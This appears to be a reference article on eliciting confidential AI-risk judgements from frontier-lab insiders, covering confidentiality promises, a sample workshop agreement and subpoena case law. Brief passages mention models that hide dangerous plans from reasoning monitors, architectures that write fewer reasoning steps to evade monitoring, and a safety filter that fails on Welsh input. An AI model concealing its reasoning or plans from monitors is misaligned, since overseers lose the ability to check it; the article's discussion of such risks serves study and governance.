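# Off-the-record elicitation of frontier AI risk judgements

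## What off-the-record elicitation is and why it is used for frontier AI

Off-the-record elicitation means asking people who build, test or oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day (frontier AI) what they think the risks are, on the understanding that nobody will publish their words or attribute them. The word "elicitation" comes from decision analysis, where an analyst draws a judgement out of an expert in a form that others can use. Many of the relevant experts work at the few companies that train frontier models, known as frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

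Some off-the-record elicitation is informal. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she talks with frontier lab researchers off the record for an hour at a time and asks for their broad views on AI and its effects. Other organisers hold closed workshops under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Others collect anonymous numerical estimates.

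A risk judgement may be a probability, a ranking of dangers or a view on whether a safeguard works. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Anthropic, gave all three in public in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

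Hubinger's position helps him more with some of these judgements than with others. As head of the relevant team, he should know whether Anthropic has a workable plan, which is close to a plain fact. The probability of extinction within ten years also depends on what governments, competitors and future models will do, and he may know little more about that than a well-read outsider. Inside knowledge probably helps most with judgements about particular models and safeguards.

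### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can test a released model and read what its developer publishes about it, but much of the other information stays inside the company. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Kumar, wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how large the risks of different harms are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

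Outside access has grown since then, within limits. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded the models' architectures (their internal designs) because it saw a high risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes both arrangements. The exclusion of architectures is serious because several safety researchers spent that summer warning about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps, making it harder to monitor. Outside evaluators who can't see the architecture have to rely on what insiders are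 willing to tell them.

### Why insiders say less in public

Contracts that restrict what staff can say are the best-documented reason for off-the-record elicitation. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI soon retreated. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

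The "right to warn" letter followed within weeks. Its signatories asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to provide a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be able to criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential risk information after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help them much because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

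The list of signatures is itself evidence. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the thirteen signatories. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), OpenAI answered that staff could already use an anonymous integrity hotline and other internal channels. The company also said that it had to protect the confidentiality of its technology from malicious actors, including countries that want to overtake the United States in AI. The confidentiality argument has some force, because an honest account of how a safeguard fails can help an attacker or a competitor. A conscientious employee may keep quiet for that reason alone.

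Two years later, current AI company employees are stating grave views under their own names, which hardly any of the 2024 signatories dared to do. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a public post by Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saying that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

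By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" unrelated to safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They wrote to OpenAI that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*).

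For anyone planning confidential interviews, the conduct of the investigation matters more than the motive for the dismissals, which outsiders cannot settle. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute and nobody has measured that fear, but a lab employee who reads the story can reasonably conclude that a private conversation with an outsider is risky, whatever the outsider promises.

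Some AI researchers still work under restrictive contracts. In autumn 2026 some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain found that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for life. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. One employee doubted that a court would uphold the clause but thought it would still frighten colleagues. In the United States, a bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

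Equity can influence what people say even without a clause, since an employee who holds shares has a stake in the company's reputation. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. It is not obvious whether such a stake encourages or discourages warnings. Bad news about safety may hurt a valuation, but talk of world-changing danger also advertises a powerful product, and Coxon felt the need to say that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

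The remaining reasons are harder to document. Employees who believe their company is the most responsible of the competitors will hesitate to embarrass it, and Coxon describes this belief as common at Anthropic. Another reason is influence, which depends on access that employees lose when they leave the job. Before his dismissal, Balesni was discussing a proposal against opaque model designs with a board member and a senior executive at OpenAI. Social standing also matters. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer", the label for people who expect catastrophe from AI, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

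### How common candid talk is

Coxon wrote, in posts quoted by TheWrap, that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". His colleagues seem to have recognised the description. After he posted, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report cited in Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return*. KSL reports that Anthropic says it has always been transparent about the risks.

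Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) met a similar gap in quite different industries. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, they held about five hours of open-ended discussion with five people who handle AI risk at work: three from a medical device manufacturer, a cyber-security expert who works on machine learning in vehicles, and someone who had worked on policy for the UK medical device regulator. In their experience, candid talk about risk is "commonplace amongst practitioners" but hard to get on the record. Many partners in their wider project refused to go on the record about what they were doing with AI. The device manufacturer required a non-disclosure agreement and the right to approve reports of the discussions.

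Off-the-record elicitation can uncover details that a general risk framework is unlikely to reveal. For example, the cyber-security expert described a braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the system told him that their vehicle had no machine learning.

Crabtree and his co-authors made their remark about candour to explain how they chose their participants. They did not measure candour, and nobody in the study worked at a frontier developer. The remark makes Coxon's account more believable but does not confirm it.

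### Why private talk can still mislead

People may adjust what they say to the listener even in private, so off-the-record remarks don't always show what they really think. Sun's interviewees were sometimes friends and sometimes strangers, and a person who knows what the listener worries about may express the same worry out of politeness, or the opposite one for effect. One man at a conference workshop told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans, whereas he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show. He may have meant it, but he may also have enjoyed being the one person in the room to say so. Sun does not think the view is common in the labs.

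Some private talk is lobbying. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, a critic of the draft federal bill he describes, says Anthropic circulated it quietly. On his reading, the bill would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. Company representatives talk to officials in private because they want something, and a closed briefing on risk may serve the same end.

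Gossip is a subtler problem, because the people who pass it on are usually sincere. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This is his impression of colleagues, and he gave no figures. In a small community, an interviewer can hear one striking story from five people and mistake them for five witnesses unless the interviewer asks how each of them knows it.

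Candid answers can still be wrong. Coxon told Mills that there is "maybe excessive paranoia" inside the labs about OpenAI and about China, and that it can help to justify pushing ahead. Confidentiality does not correct a belief that a whole group shares. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish commentary on the DeepMind dispute, argues that criticising an employer does not make someone impartial, and that the critic may misjudge the risk or lack context. Confidentiality also removes an incentive to be accurate, since a forecaster who is never named loses little reputation when a forecast fails. Whether confidentiality makes answers more accurate on balance is an empirical question, and a later section covers the experiments.

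### Three kinds of evidence

Judgements about frontier AI risk reach the public in three main ways. The first is unrecorded or confidential talk, such as Sun's interviews or a closed workshop. "Confidential" here means that the organiser knows who said what and promises not to tell, while "anonymous" means that nobody, including the organiser, can link an answer to a person. In these conversations the interviewer can ask why people hold a view, but everyone else depends on the interviewer's summary. For example, Sun reports that almost every researcher she asked had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, and that most people she knows in the industry expect mass job displacement within a few years. Readers cannot tell how many researchers she asked or how she chose them.

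Confidential surveys are the second kind. The organisers put the same questions to a defined group and publish the totals without attributing individual answers. Readers can inspect the wording, the response rate and the spread of answers, but they usually cannot tell which respondents have worked with an unreleased model and which are guessing from published papers.

The third is named public statements. Readers know the speaker's job, can guess at the speaker's incentives, and can catch reporting errors. For example, KSL reported that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction below 10%, but his post gives a figure above 10%. Anyone can check the post and correct the mistake. If he had made the remark at a closed dinner, the wrong number might have circulated indefinitely.

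Real cases do not always fit a single category. The 2024 letter had both named and anonymous signatures, and Crabtree and colleagues recorded their discussions, then published extracts under pseudonyms.

Most large surveys of AI experts, including those behind the median probabilities of catastrophe that newspapers often quote, belong to the second kind. Participants in a closed workshop and in one of these surveys both answer under some promise of confidentiality, so comparing their answers does not show how experts' private opinions differ from their public ones. If the workshop yields higher estimates, the cause could be who accepted the invitation, how the organiser put the question, or how participants influenced one another in the room.

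Named statements have a selection problem of their own. Wang guessed that the signatories of the July 2026 letter made up roughly 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Even if she is right, about nine in ten did not sign. Presumably some of them disagree with the letter and others agree but fear for their jobs. The public record does not show how many are in each group.

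## Choosing the promise of confidentiality

A promise of confidentiality must specify what listeners may repeat, to whom, whom it binds, and what happens to someone who breaks it. The familiar labels mostly cover what listeners may repeat and leave the rest to habit. Habits differ between newsrooms, ministries and AI companies, so an organiser who relies on a label may promise different things to different people in the same room.

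### Labels from journalism

American reporters use a range of labels for the terms on which a source speaks. The least restrictive, "on the record", means they can quote the speaker by name. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) tells reporters to assume a conversation is on the record unless the source negotiates something else at the start.

**Off the record** is the strictest label and the one people most often misunderstand. The Associated Press defines it as information that reporters cannot publish, but generally lets them pursue the same information with other sources. Under the State Department's ground rules for interviewing US officials, the information is only for the reporter's education and nothing from it can appear in the story. If a lab employee says off the record that a safety test failed, a reporter can follow the Associated Press rule by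 publishing what the employee's colleagues confirm, but the employee may still feel betrayed. According to a journalism textbook from Oxford University Press, some people say "off the record" when they would accept being quoted without their name.

The usual term for quotation without a name is **background**, and the textbook treats **not for attribution** as a synonym. Listeners may publish the speaker's exact words, with a description of the speaker's position in place of the name. Choosing the description is difficult. Readers learn almost nothing from "an employee of an AI company", but "a researcher who tests biological risks at Anthropic" might let colleagues identify the speaker. A description can also be true but misleading. Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Cheney, asked the reporter Judith Miller to call him a "former Hill staffer", which was true because he had worked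 in Congress years earlier. A former safety researcher who now sells compliance software could similarly ask to be described only by the old job.

On **deep background**, listeners may use the information but may not refer to any source. The Minnesota Board of Water and Soil Resources also rules out direct quotation. The State Department's definition contradicts itself by allowing the information to help present the story but forbidding any use of it in the story. In a report on AI risk, a claim given on deep background appears as the organiser's own knowledge, so readers cannot tell that it came from someone else.

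These promises bind only the people who agreed to them beforehand. After a dispute between Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the NPR journalist Mary Louise Kelly, the public radio station KGOU explained that, by convention, an official cannot unilaterally declare a conversation off the record, before or after it takes place. A workshop guest who adds "that was off the record, by the way" has only made a request, though considerate listeners will usually honour it.

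Journalists can face consequences for breaking a promise of confidentiality. Associated Press staff who break its policies risk dismissal, and any reporter who exposes a source will find it harder to recruit others. A think tank that uses the same terms has only its reputation to lose. It also has to decide who else will learn the names. The Associated Press requires a manager to know who each unnamed source is, and RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcast journalists, advises reporters to warn sources about such a policy. In a research project, the people who learn the names are co-authors, transcribers and sometimes funders.

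In *What "Off The Record" Means*, from Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, the reporter Matt Flegenheimer advises dropping the jargon and asking plain questions at the start: whether he can name the person, whether he can use the information without the name, and whether he can describe the person's job. An organiser can do the same.

### The Chatham House Rule

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London policy institute that created the Chatham House Rule in 1927 to give speakers anonymity and refined its wording in 1992 and 2002. Under the current text, published on the institute's website, participants "are free to use the information received", but may reveal neither "the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker ...". Any group can adopt the Rule for all or part of a meeting.

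Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat everything they heard to anyone, including a journalist. They must not reveal who spoke, whom the speaker works for or who else was there, including people who said nothing. According to Wadds' *Chatham House Rule explained* (2017), the Rule forbids attribution by implication as well as by name.

The version of the Rule on the Institute's page in March 2001 (Chatham House, 2001) also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a meeting of the Institute. Today's text has no such condition, so the 2002 revision presumably removed it. The Estonian think tank ICDS still prints a version with both conditions in *The Chatham House Rule*. The difference matters in a field as small as frontier AI safety. Under the present wording, a guest may write "I heard at a workshop in Oxford last week that one lab's monitoring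 barely works", and colleagues who know which lab staff were in Oxford last week can guess the speaker and the lab.

For this reason the organiser should read the text of the Chatham House Rule aloud. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* recommends either doing this or sending the text in advance, with a written record that the Rule applies. Chatham House uses the Rule at only a small proportion of its meetings. When the Rule is not strict enough, Chatham House may hold an event off the record, a term its code defines in the same words as the Associated Press.

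The usual sanction for a breach is exclusion from future meetings. Chatham House can send a warning letter, end a membership in serious cases, or refuse to have a non-member back, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other people's events. The Continuity Forum, another host, promises in *The Chatham House Rule explained* to exclude offenders from all its later meetings. According to the 2001 page, the Rule depends on people seeing it as "morally binding" where a host has no sanctions. Exclusion is a serious penalty in a yearly series that everybody in the field wants to attend, but it means little at a one-off workshop. The host also has to find out who talked before it can exclude them.

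Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, recommend a Chatham House norm for AI safety meetings between countries, particularly the United States and China. They expect people to speak more freely under it, and they think it can keep a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. They concede that it may reduce accountability, and they doubt that it suits meetings between governments. They are undecided about hiding the guest list from the public, because secrecy lowers the political risk of attending but denies participants credit for it. They suggest announcing some of the names as a compromise, though outsiders will then tend to attribute anything that leaks to the people named.

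### Promises that a court could enforce

A signed **non-disclosure agreement** sets out what information it covers and who may receive it, typically advisers and employees who need to know. It binds the people and organisations that sign it. If one of them breaks it, the other can sue, but may recover little without proof of loss. Financier Worldwide's *Locked in by confidentiality* describes an investor who breached its confidentiality obligations to a company that could not prove any loss. A researcher who suspects that a leaked remark cost her a promotion would face the same difficulty.

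The wording of the agreement matters as well. In *Illiquidx v Altana* (2026), an English Court of Appeal case about a business opportunity, the parties disputed the meaning of "public domain", which their signed agreement did not define. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the judges held that information enters the public domain only when it is so generally accessible that nobody can regard it as confidential. Clifford Chance's *Altana & Illiquidx Appeal* (2026) explains that newsletters containing much of the detail had gone to some 500 people without putting the information in the public domain. By that standard, information does not stop being confidential merely because twenty people in a room have heard it.

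A duty of confidence can also arise in English law without a contract. The standard test comes from *Coco v Clark* (1969). The information must be confidential in nature, the speaker must have shared it in circumstances that create an obligation, and the listener must have used it without permission. In *De Maudsley v Palumbo* (1995), a man sued over his idea for an all-night club, but the court could not infer an obligation from the circumstances. An explicit agreement, accepted before anyone speaks, makes that outcome much less likely. A claim may still fail if the information was never confidential, such as an opinion the speaker has already posted online. An unreleased test result would probably qualify, but it may belong to the speaker's employer, which could then use the same law against the speaker.

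In the United States, a broken promise can lead to damages even without a contract. During the 1982 campaign for governor of Minnesota, Dan Cohen gave reporters information after they promised not to name him. Their editors overruled them and printed his name, and Cohen lost his job. He won $200,000 under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make a promise binding when someone predictably acts on it and it would be unjust not to enforce it. The US Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1991) that the constitutional protection of the press did not bar his claim. American Journalism Review's *A Source May Hit You With Estoppel* points out that the doctrine leaves juries to decide when someone made a promise and when justice requires its enforcement. An interviewer whose institute has the last word on publication is in the same position as Cohen's reporters, who promised something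 their editors controlled.

A non-disclosure agreement is often unsuitable for interviews with lab staff. It puts the interviewer's and the employee's names on a document that shows they talked, and it doesn't release the employee from existing obligations to the employer. If the company signs, it may ask for control over the results, as the medical device manufacturer in the study by Crabtree and colleagues did. Such agreements work better when a company wants to show its internal documents to a few named experts.

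### Anonymity and keeping no record

**Full anonymity** hides names from the organiser too. Online News Association's *Confidential sources* notes that the term "anonymous source" is inaccurate from the journalist's side, because the journalist usually knows who the source is. Similarly, if each respondent gets a personal link and the organiser keeps the list, a survey described as anonymous is actually confidential.

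If responses are truly anonymous, the organiser may publish every answer and has no names to reveal. Bad design can break the promise of anonymity, for instance when the survey software stores network addresses, and the organiser may never notice. Respondents can also identify themselves by describing an incident that only they witnessed. The drawback of anonymity is that nobody can ask respondents how they know something or check that they work where they claim to.

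In a **no-record meeting**, the organiser makes no recording, transcript or attributed notes. This binds the guests only if they also agree to put away their phones and notebooks. It doesn't settle what people may repeat from memory, so it needs a second promise. The Chatham House Rule would let a guest publish the substance of the discussion the next morning, while what Azeus Convene's *What is the Chatham House Rule?* calls the Vegas Rule would forbid repeating any of it outside the room. A guest who secretly records the meeting risks exclusion, and perhaps a lawsuit if there was an explicit agreement, but only after the recording has been made.

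### Which promise suits which purpose

The ratings below follow from what each promise permits. The last column gives the cost to anyone who later wants to check the result.

| Promise | Free discussion | Quotable evidence | Numerical estimates | Warning of a specific danger | Cost in later checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the record | Good, once everyone agrees what it means | None | Poor: they stay unpublished | Useful as a lead to other sources | Readers have nothing to check |
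| Deep background | Good in one-to-one talks | Claims without quotations | Poor: readers cannot tell whose they are | Usable if someone else confirms it | Readers cannot tell that a source exists |
| Background, or not for attribution | Fair: people watch their wording | Good | Fair, with a job description | Good: the description can show how the speaker knows | Readers depend on an honest description |
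| Chatham House Rule | Good for groups | Fair: quotations without names or employers | Fair: a show of hands exposes people | Poor: details point to the speaker | Readers cannot count the separate witnesses |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Fair: signing makes people wary | Only what the text allows | Fair | Good for showing documents to named experts | Outsiders must trust those who signed |
| Full anonymity | None, because nobody can converse | Weak: written comments from unknown people | Good | Poor: no follow-up questions | Nobody can confirm who answered |
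| No record | Good, with a second promise | Poor | Poor, unless on paper slips | Poor: details get lost | Nobody can settle what a speaker said |

Warnings and opinions need different treatment. A warning such as "the filter on this model fails when users write in Welsh" is factual, and the recipient has to ask the speaker follow-up questions. Speaking on background, or confidentially to one named recipient, allows that. A probability of catastrophe is an opinion, and the Associated Press would not print one from an unnamed source, because its rules accept only information from such sources and exclude "opinion or speculation". Organisers who collect risk judgements can't adopt that rule, because they are collecting opinions. They can copy some of the agency's other practices, such as making sure a second person knows who the sources are, and telling readers why the speaker wanted protection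 and what motive they may have had.

### A workshop for twenty people

Suppose an institute invites twenty people to discuss whether software that reads a model's written reasoning would catch the model hiding a dangerous plan. Nine of them work for three frontier developers, five are outside evaluators, four are academics and two are government officials. The institute wants frank talk and a finding it can publish. The chair opens the meeting by saying "this is off the record, of course", and everybody nods.

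A week later, an evaluator objects to the institute's draft summary because he took "off the record" in the State Department's sense and thought nobody could publish anything. An academic who assumed that the Chatham House Rule applied has already posted that staff at one developer doubt their own monitoring. One of the officials believes he has to report a security lapse he heard about, which shocks the engineer who mentioned it. The institute can't fairly exclude any of them, because the chair never told them what they were agreeing to.

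A workable promise for the same meeting treats the discussion, the numbers and the published finding separately. The chair could send this text in advance and read it out on the day, after a lawyer has checked it against local law:

> This promise covers everything we say between arrival and departure, including over lunch, and you accept it by staying. You may use what you learn here, but you may not reveal, directly or by hints, who said it, whom that person works for, who else attended, or that you learned it at this meeting. We will not record the meeting. One colleague, [name], will take notes without names, and only [name] and [name] will see them. We will publish a summary of where the group agreed and disagreed. It will state how many participants came from companies, government and elsewhere, but will name no person or employer. You will have seven days to object to any passage that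 could identify you, and we will quote you only if you approve the exact words and the description of you. You will write numerical estimates on unsigned slips, and we will publish results only for the whole group. This promise has three exceptions. First, if a court, or an authority with the legal power to do so, orders one of us to disclose something, that person may have to obey. We will warn you first if the law allows it. Second, some people here must pass certain information to an employer or authority. They will now tell us what those duties cover, and please do not say anything in front of them that you would not want them to report. Third, anyone who learns of a specific danger that is likely to kill or seriously injure people soon may tell someone able to prevent it. They will reveal as little as they can, and will speak to [name] and to the person concerned first if there is time.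 Nothing here changes what you owe your employer. If you break this promise, we will not invite you again.

The exceptions for court orders and reporting duties mostly cover disclosures the organiser cannot prevent. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists disclosure required by statute and disclosure ordered by a court among the defences to a claim for breach of confidence. Stating these exceptions may make participants less candid. An engineer who hears that an official in the room has reporting duties, for example, may not mention a security lapse. But she makes that choice knowingly, and the chair can also hold one session without the officials.

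The exception for imminent harm is more of a choice. A survey described in Indiana University Media School's *Supreme Court rules on betraying sources' anonymity* found that journalists usually reveal a source only as a last resort, for reasons such as saving a life or preventing a serious crime. At a workshop on AI risk the wording has to be narrow, because some guests believe that AI may kill everyone and could use a loose exception to justify almost any leak. The exception would not cover Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which concerns no particular event, but it would probably cover a remark that a company will release a model on Friday even though its safeguard against helping with bioweapons has stopped working. Many cases will fall between these two, so the text names a person to consult.

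Under this promise, the institute could publish that, say, thirteen of the twenty participants expected the monitoring to miss a hidden plan, along with the exact question and the participants' sectors. It could not publish a breakdown by company, because if all three people from one developer gave the same answer, that company's total would reveal what each of them wrote. Readers would therefore never learn whether staff at one developer were more worried than staff at another, though some readers would badly want to know.

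Removing names from the summary is not enough either. The State Department once posted the transcript of a background call with numbered titles in place of the speakers' names. The document still identified the diplomat Michael McFaul, according to The Moscow Times' *Oops McFaul Outed in Government Transcript of Off the Record Call*. The seven days for objections help because participants are more likely than the institute to notice a phrase their colleagues would recognise.

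## Protecting notes and recordings from subpoenas

An institute's promise of confidentiality to its workshop guests binds the institute and the guests who accept it, but not a court. In the United States, either side in a lawsuit can send a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, to people who have no part in the dispute. Most subpoenas of this kind arrive during discovery, when each side collects documents and testimony. A lawyer can usually issue one without asking a judge, and a judge considers it only if somebody objects or refuses to comply.

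A promise of confidentiality is not normally a sufficient objection to a subpoena. A researcher who wants to keep interview notes private needs either a statute that forbids disclosure or a court willing to weigh the damage to research against the litigant's need for evidence. Courts sometimes do this, and a well-known example involves an earlier generation of technology companies.

### Cusumano v. Microsoft

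In 1998 the US government and several states were suing Microsoft over how it had promoted its Internet Explorer browser against Netscape's Navigator. Microsoft's main defence was that Netscape had lost its lead through its own mistakes. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School had just written a book about Netscape, and several quotations in the manuscript suggested such mistakes. Microsoft obtained a copy and wanted the interviews behind it.

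The professors had interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees under a two-level confidentiality protocol, which Judge Selya (1998) describes in *In Re: Michael A. Cusumano*. They signed a non-disclosure agreement with Netscape that let them reveal its proprietary information only on a court order, and only after warning Netscape and giving it a chance to object. They also promised the individual employees orally that, in return for permission to record, they would show each person any quotation attributed to them, so that the person could correct it or object to it. This promise was fairly weak, because a Netscape official sat in on the interviews, Netscape's managers saw the planned quotations before the interviewees did, and it was never clear whether interviewees had a veto.

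Microsoft subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes, transcripts and correspondence on 18 September 1998, a month before the trial. They handed over some correspondence but refused to hand over anything else. A federal judge in Massachusetts declined to force them, and Microsoft appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

The appeal judges held that academics deserve the protection that courts already gave journalists, since scholars would also soon lose their sources if anyone could subpoena their notes. The protection covers people who intend from the outset to publish what they find. Many people had seen parts of the interviews, but the judges treated confidentiality as a matter of degree and found that the oral promise justified "significant protection". Selya added that complex legal agreements might have made the interviewees "squeamish (and thus less candid)".

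The court then applied a balancing test. The side that wants the material must show that its need is not frivolous. If it does, the researcher must give grounds for withholding the material. The judge then weighs the need for the evidence against the researcher's interest in confidentiality and the harm that disclosure would do to the flow of information to the public.

Microsoft passed the first step easily, because the tapes probably contained more evidence of Netscape's mistakes, but it lost when the judges weighed its need for the tapes against the harm of handing them over. The book named the people it quoted, and Microsoft had the manuscript while discovery was still open, so it could have questioned them directly. Microsoft replied that it had questioned one of them, the Netscape executive Richard Schell, and he could not recall making a statement that the book attributed to him. The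 judges were not persuaded. They noted that Microsoft had eight lawyers on its brief and therefore had the resources to question others. They also accepted that research on competitive industries depends on insiders who talk voluntarily, and that handing over the tapes would hamper the professors and other researchers like them. They gave special weight to the fact that the professors had no stake in the lawsuit.

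The interviewees still had no guarantee of confidentiality, because the trial judge kept the power to inspect individual items privately, and to order their production, if a quotation in the book materially conflicted with other evidence.

Parts of this reasoning apply poorly to off-the-record work on AI. Cusumano and Yoffie benefited from naming their sources, because Microsoft could question those people instead. A litigant who reads that "several engineers at one developer" doubt a safeguard doesn't know whom to question, so they have a stronger case for needing the notes. Hiding sources from readers may make the notes easier to subpoena. The condition about publication would also make it hard for an organiser who holds a private dinner and never intends to publish anything to claim the protection at all. An institute that plans a public summary can show that it meets the condition, provided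 it put the plan in writing before the first interview.

The ruling also binds federal courts only in the First Circuit, which is mostly New England. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, under the Ninth Circuit. Selya cites a Ninth Circuit decision, *Shoen v. Shoen*, that protected research material even when it was not confidential, so a researcher in California may have at least as much protection.

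### The Belfast Project

The First Circuit ruled the other way in 2012, in a case where the interviews concerned a murder. The Belfast Project, an oral history archive at Boston College, recorded people who had taken part in the Northern Ireland conflict, including former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). According to Havemann's *Privilege and the Belfast Project*, the historians promised interviewees to keep their testimony confidential until they died. The project's contract with the college limited that guarantee to what American law allowed, but the agreement interviewees signed omitted this limit.

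British authorities were investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA suspected of informing for the British. They learned that two former IRA members implicated in the killing, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, had given interviews to the project. Britain asked the US Department of Justice for help under a treaty on criminal investigations, and in 2011 the department subpoenaed the college. The first subpoena covered Hughes and Price. A second covered anything about McConville's death in any other interview, according to *Federal appeals court rejects academic researchers' reporter's privilege defense*, a report from RCFP, a US press freedom group.

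The college handed over the interviews with Hughes, who had died, but resisted handing over those with Price. The trial judge read the material privately and ordered the college to comply. The project's director, Ed Moloney, and its researcher Anthony McIntyre then took the case to the First Circuit and lost.

In the decisive precedent, *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), reporters had refused to identify confidential sources to grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide whether to bring criminal charges. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press did not excuse them. Justice White, writing for the majority, put the public interest in law enforcement above the interest in protecting sources, and doubted that the ruling would stop sources from talking to the press. Justice Powell supplied the fifth vote but wrote separately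 that judges should balance the two interests in each case. Havemann explains that Powell's opinion left litigants unsure how much protection remained.

The First Circuit balanced the competing interests in *Cusumano*, much as Powell recommended, but its majority refused to do so in the Belfast case. Chief Judge Lynch reasoned that if reporters' interests had not been enough to defeat a subpoena in *Branzburg*, those of academics could not be enough either. She also suggested that the college was at fault for promising more confidentiality than US law supported. Judge Torruella reached the same result but thought the researchers did have a First Amendment interest, which the Supreme Court had already weighed against the needs of a criminal investigation and found insufficient. Havemann criticises the majority for not balancing the interests and worries that foreign governments could use legal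 assistance treaties to obtain confidential research. He concedes that the result may have been right, since the interviews may have been the only source of information about the murder.

The cases ended differently largely because of who wanted the interviews and why. Microsoft was a private company defending a civil case, and it had other ways to get the same evidence. In the Belfast case, a government wanted evidence of a killing, possibly had no other source, and could invoke a treaty. Boston College's more solemn promise of confidentiality did not help it resist the subpoenas.

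The Supreme Court paused the handover in October 2012 but declined to hear the case the following year. In a separate appeal, the college cut the number of interviews it had to surrender under the second demand from 85 to 11. In 2019 a Belfast judge ruled that recordings attributed to another interviewee, Ivor Bell, were too unreliable to use as evidence, and the jury cleared him, but the police had already had the recordings for years. As Selya notes in *Cusumano*, the standard for obtaining material in discovery is much lower than for using it at trial, so a researcher can't keep a tape private by arguing that it proves nothing.

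In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI under a state consumer protection law over an intrusion in July (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena defines "you" to include all the company's employees, officers and agents, and "communication" to include discussions, meetings and notes. If an OpenAI employee had discussed the intrusion at a confidential workshop and written notes afterwards, the subpoena might cover those notes. It came from a government, as in the Belfast case, but not from a grand jury, and neither of the First Circuit's decisions settles how much protection a researcher would have against a subpoena like this.

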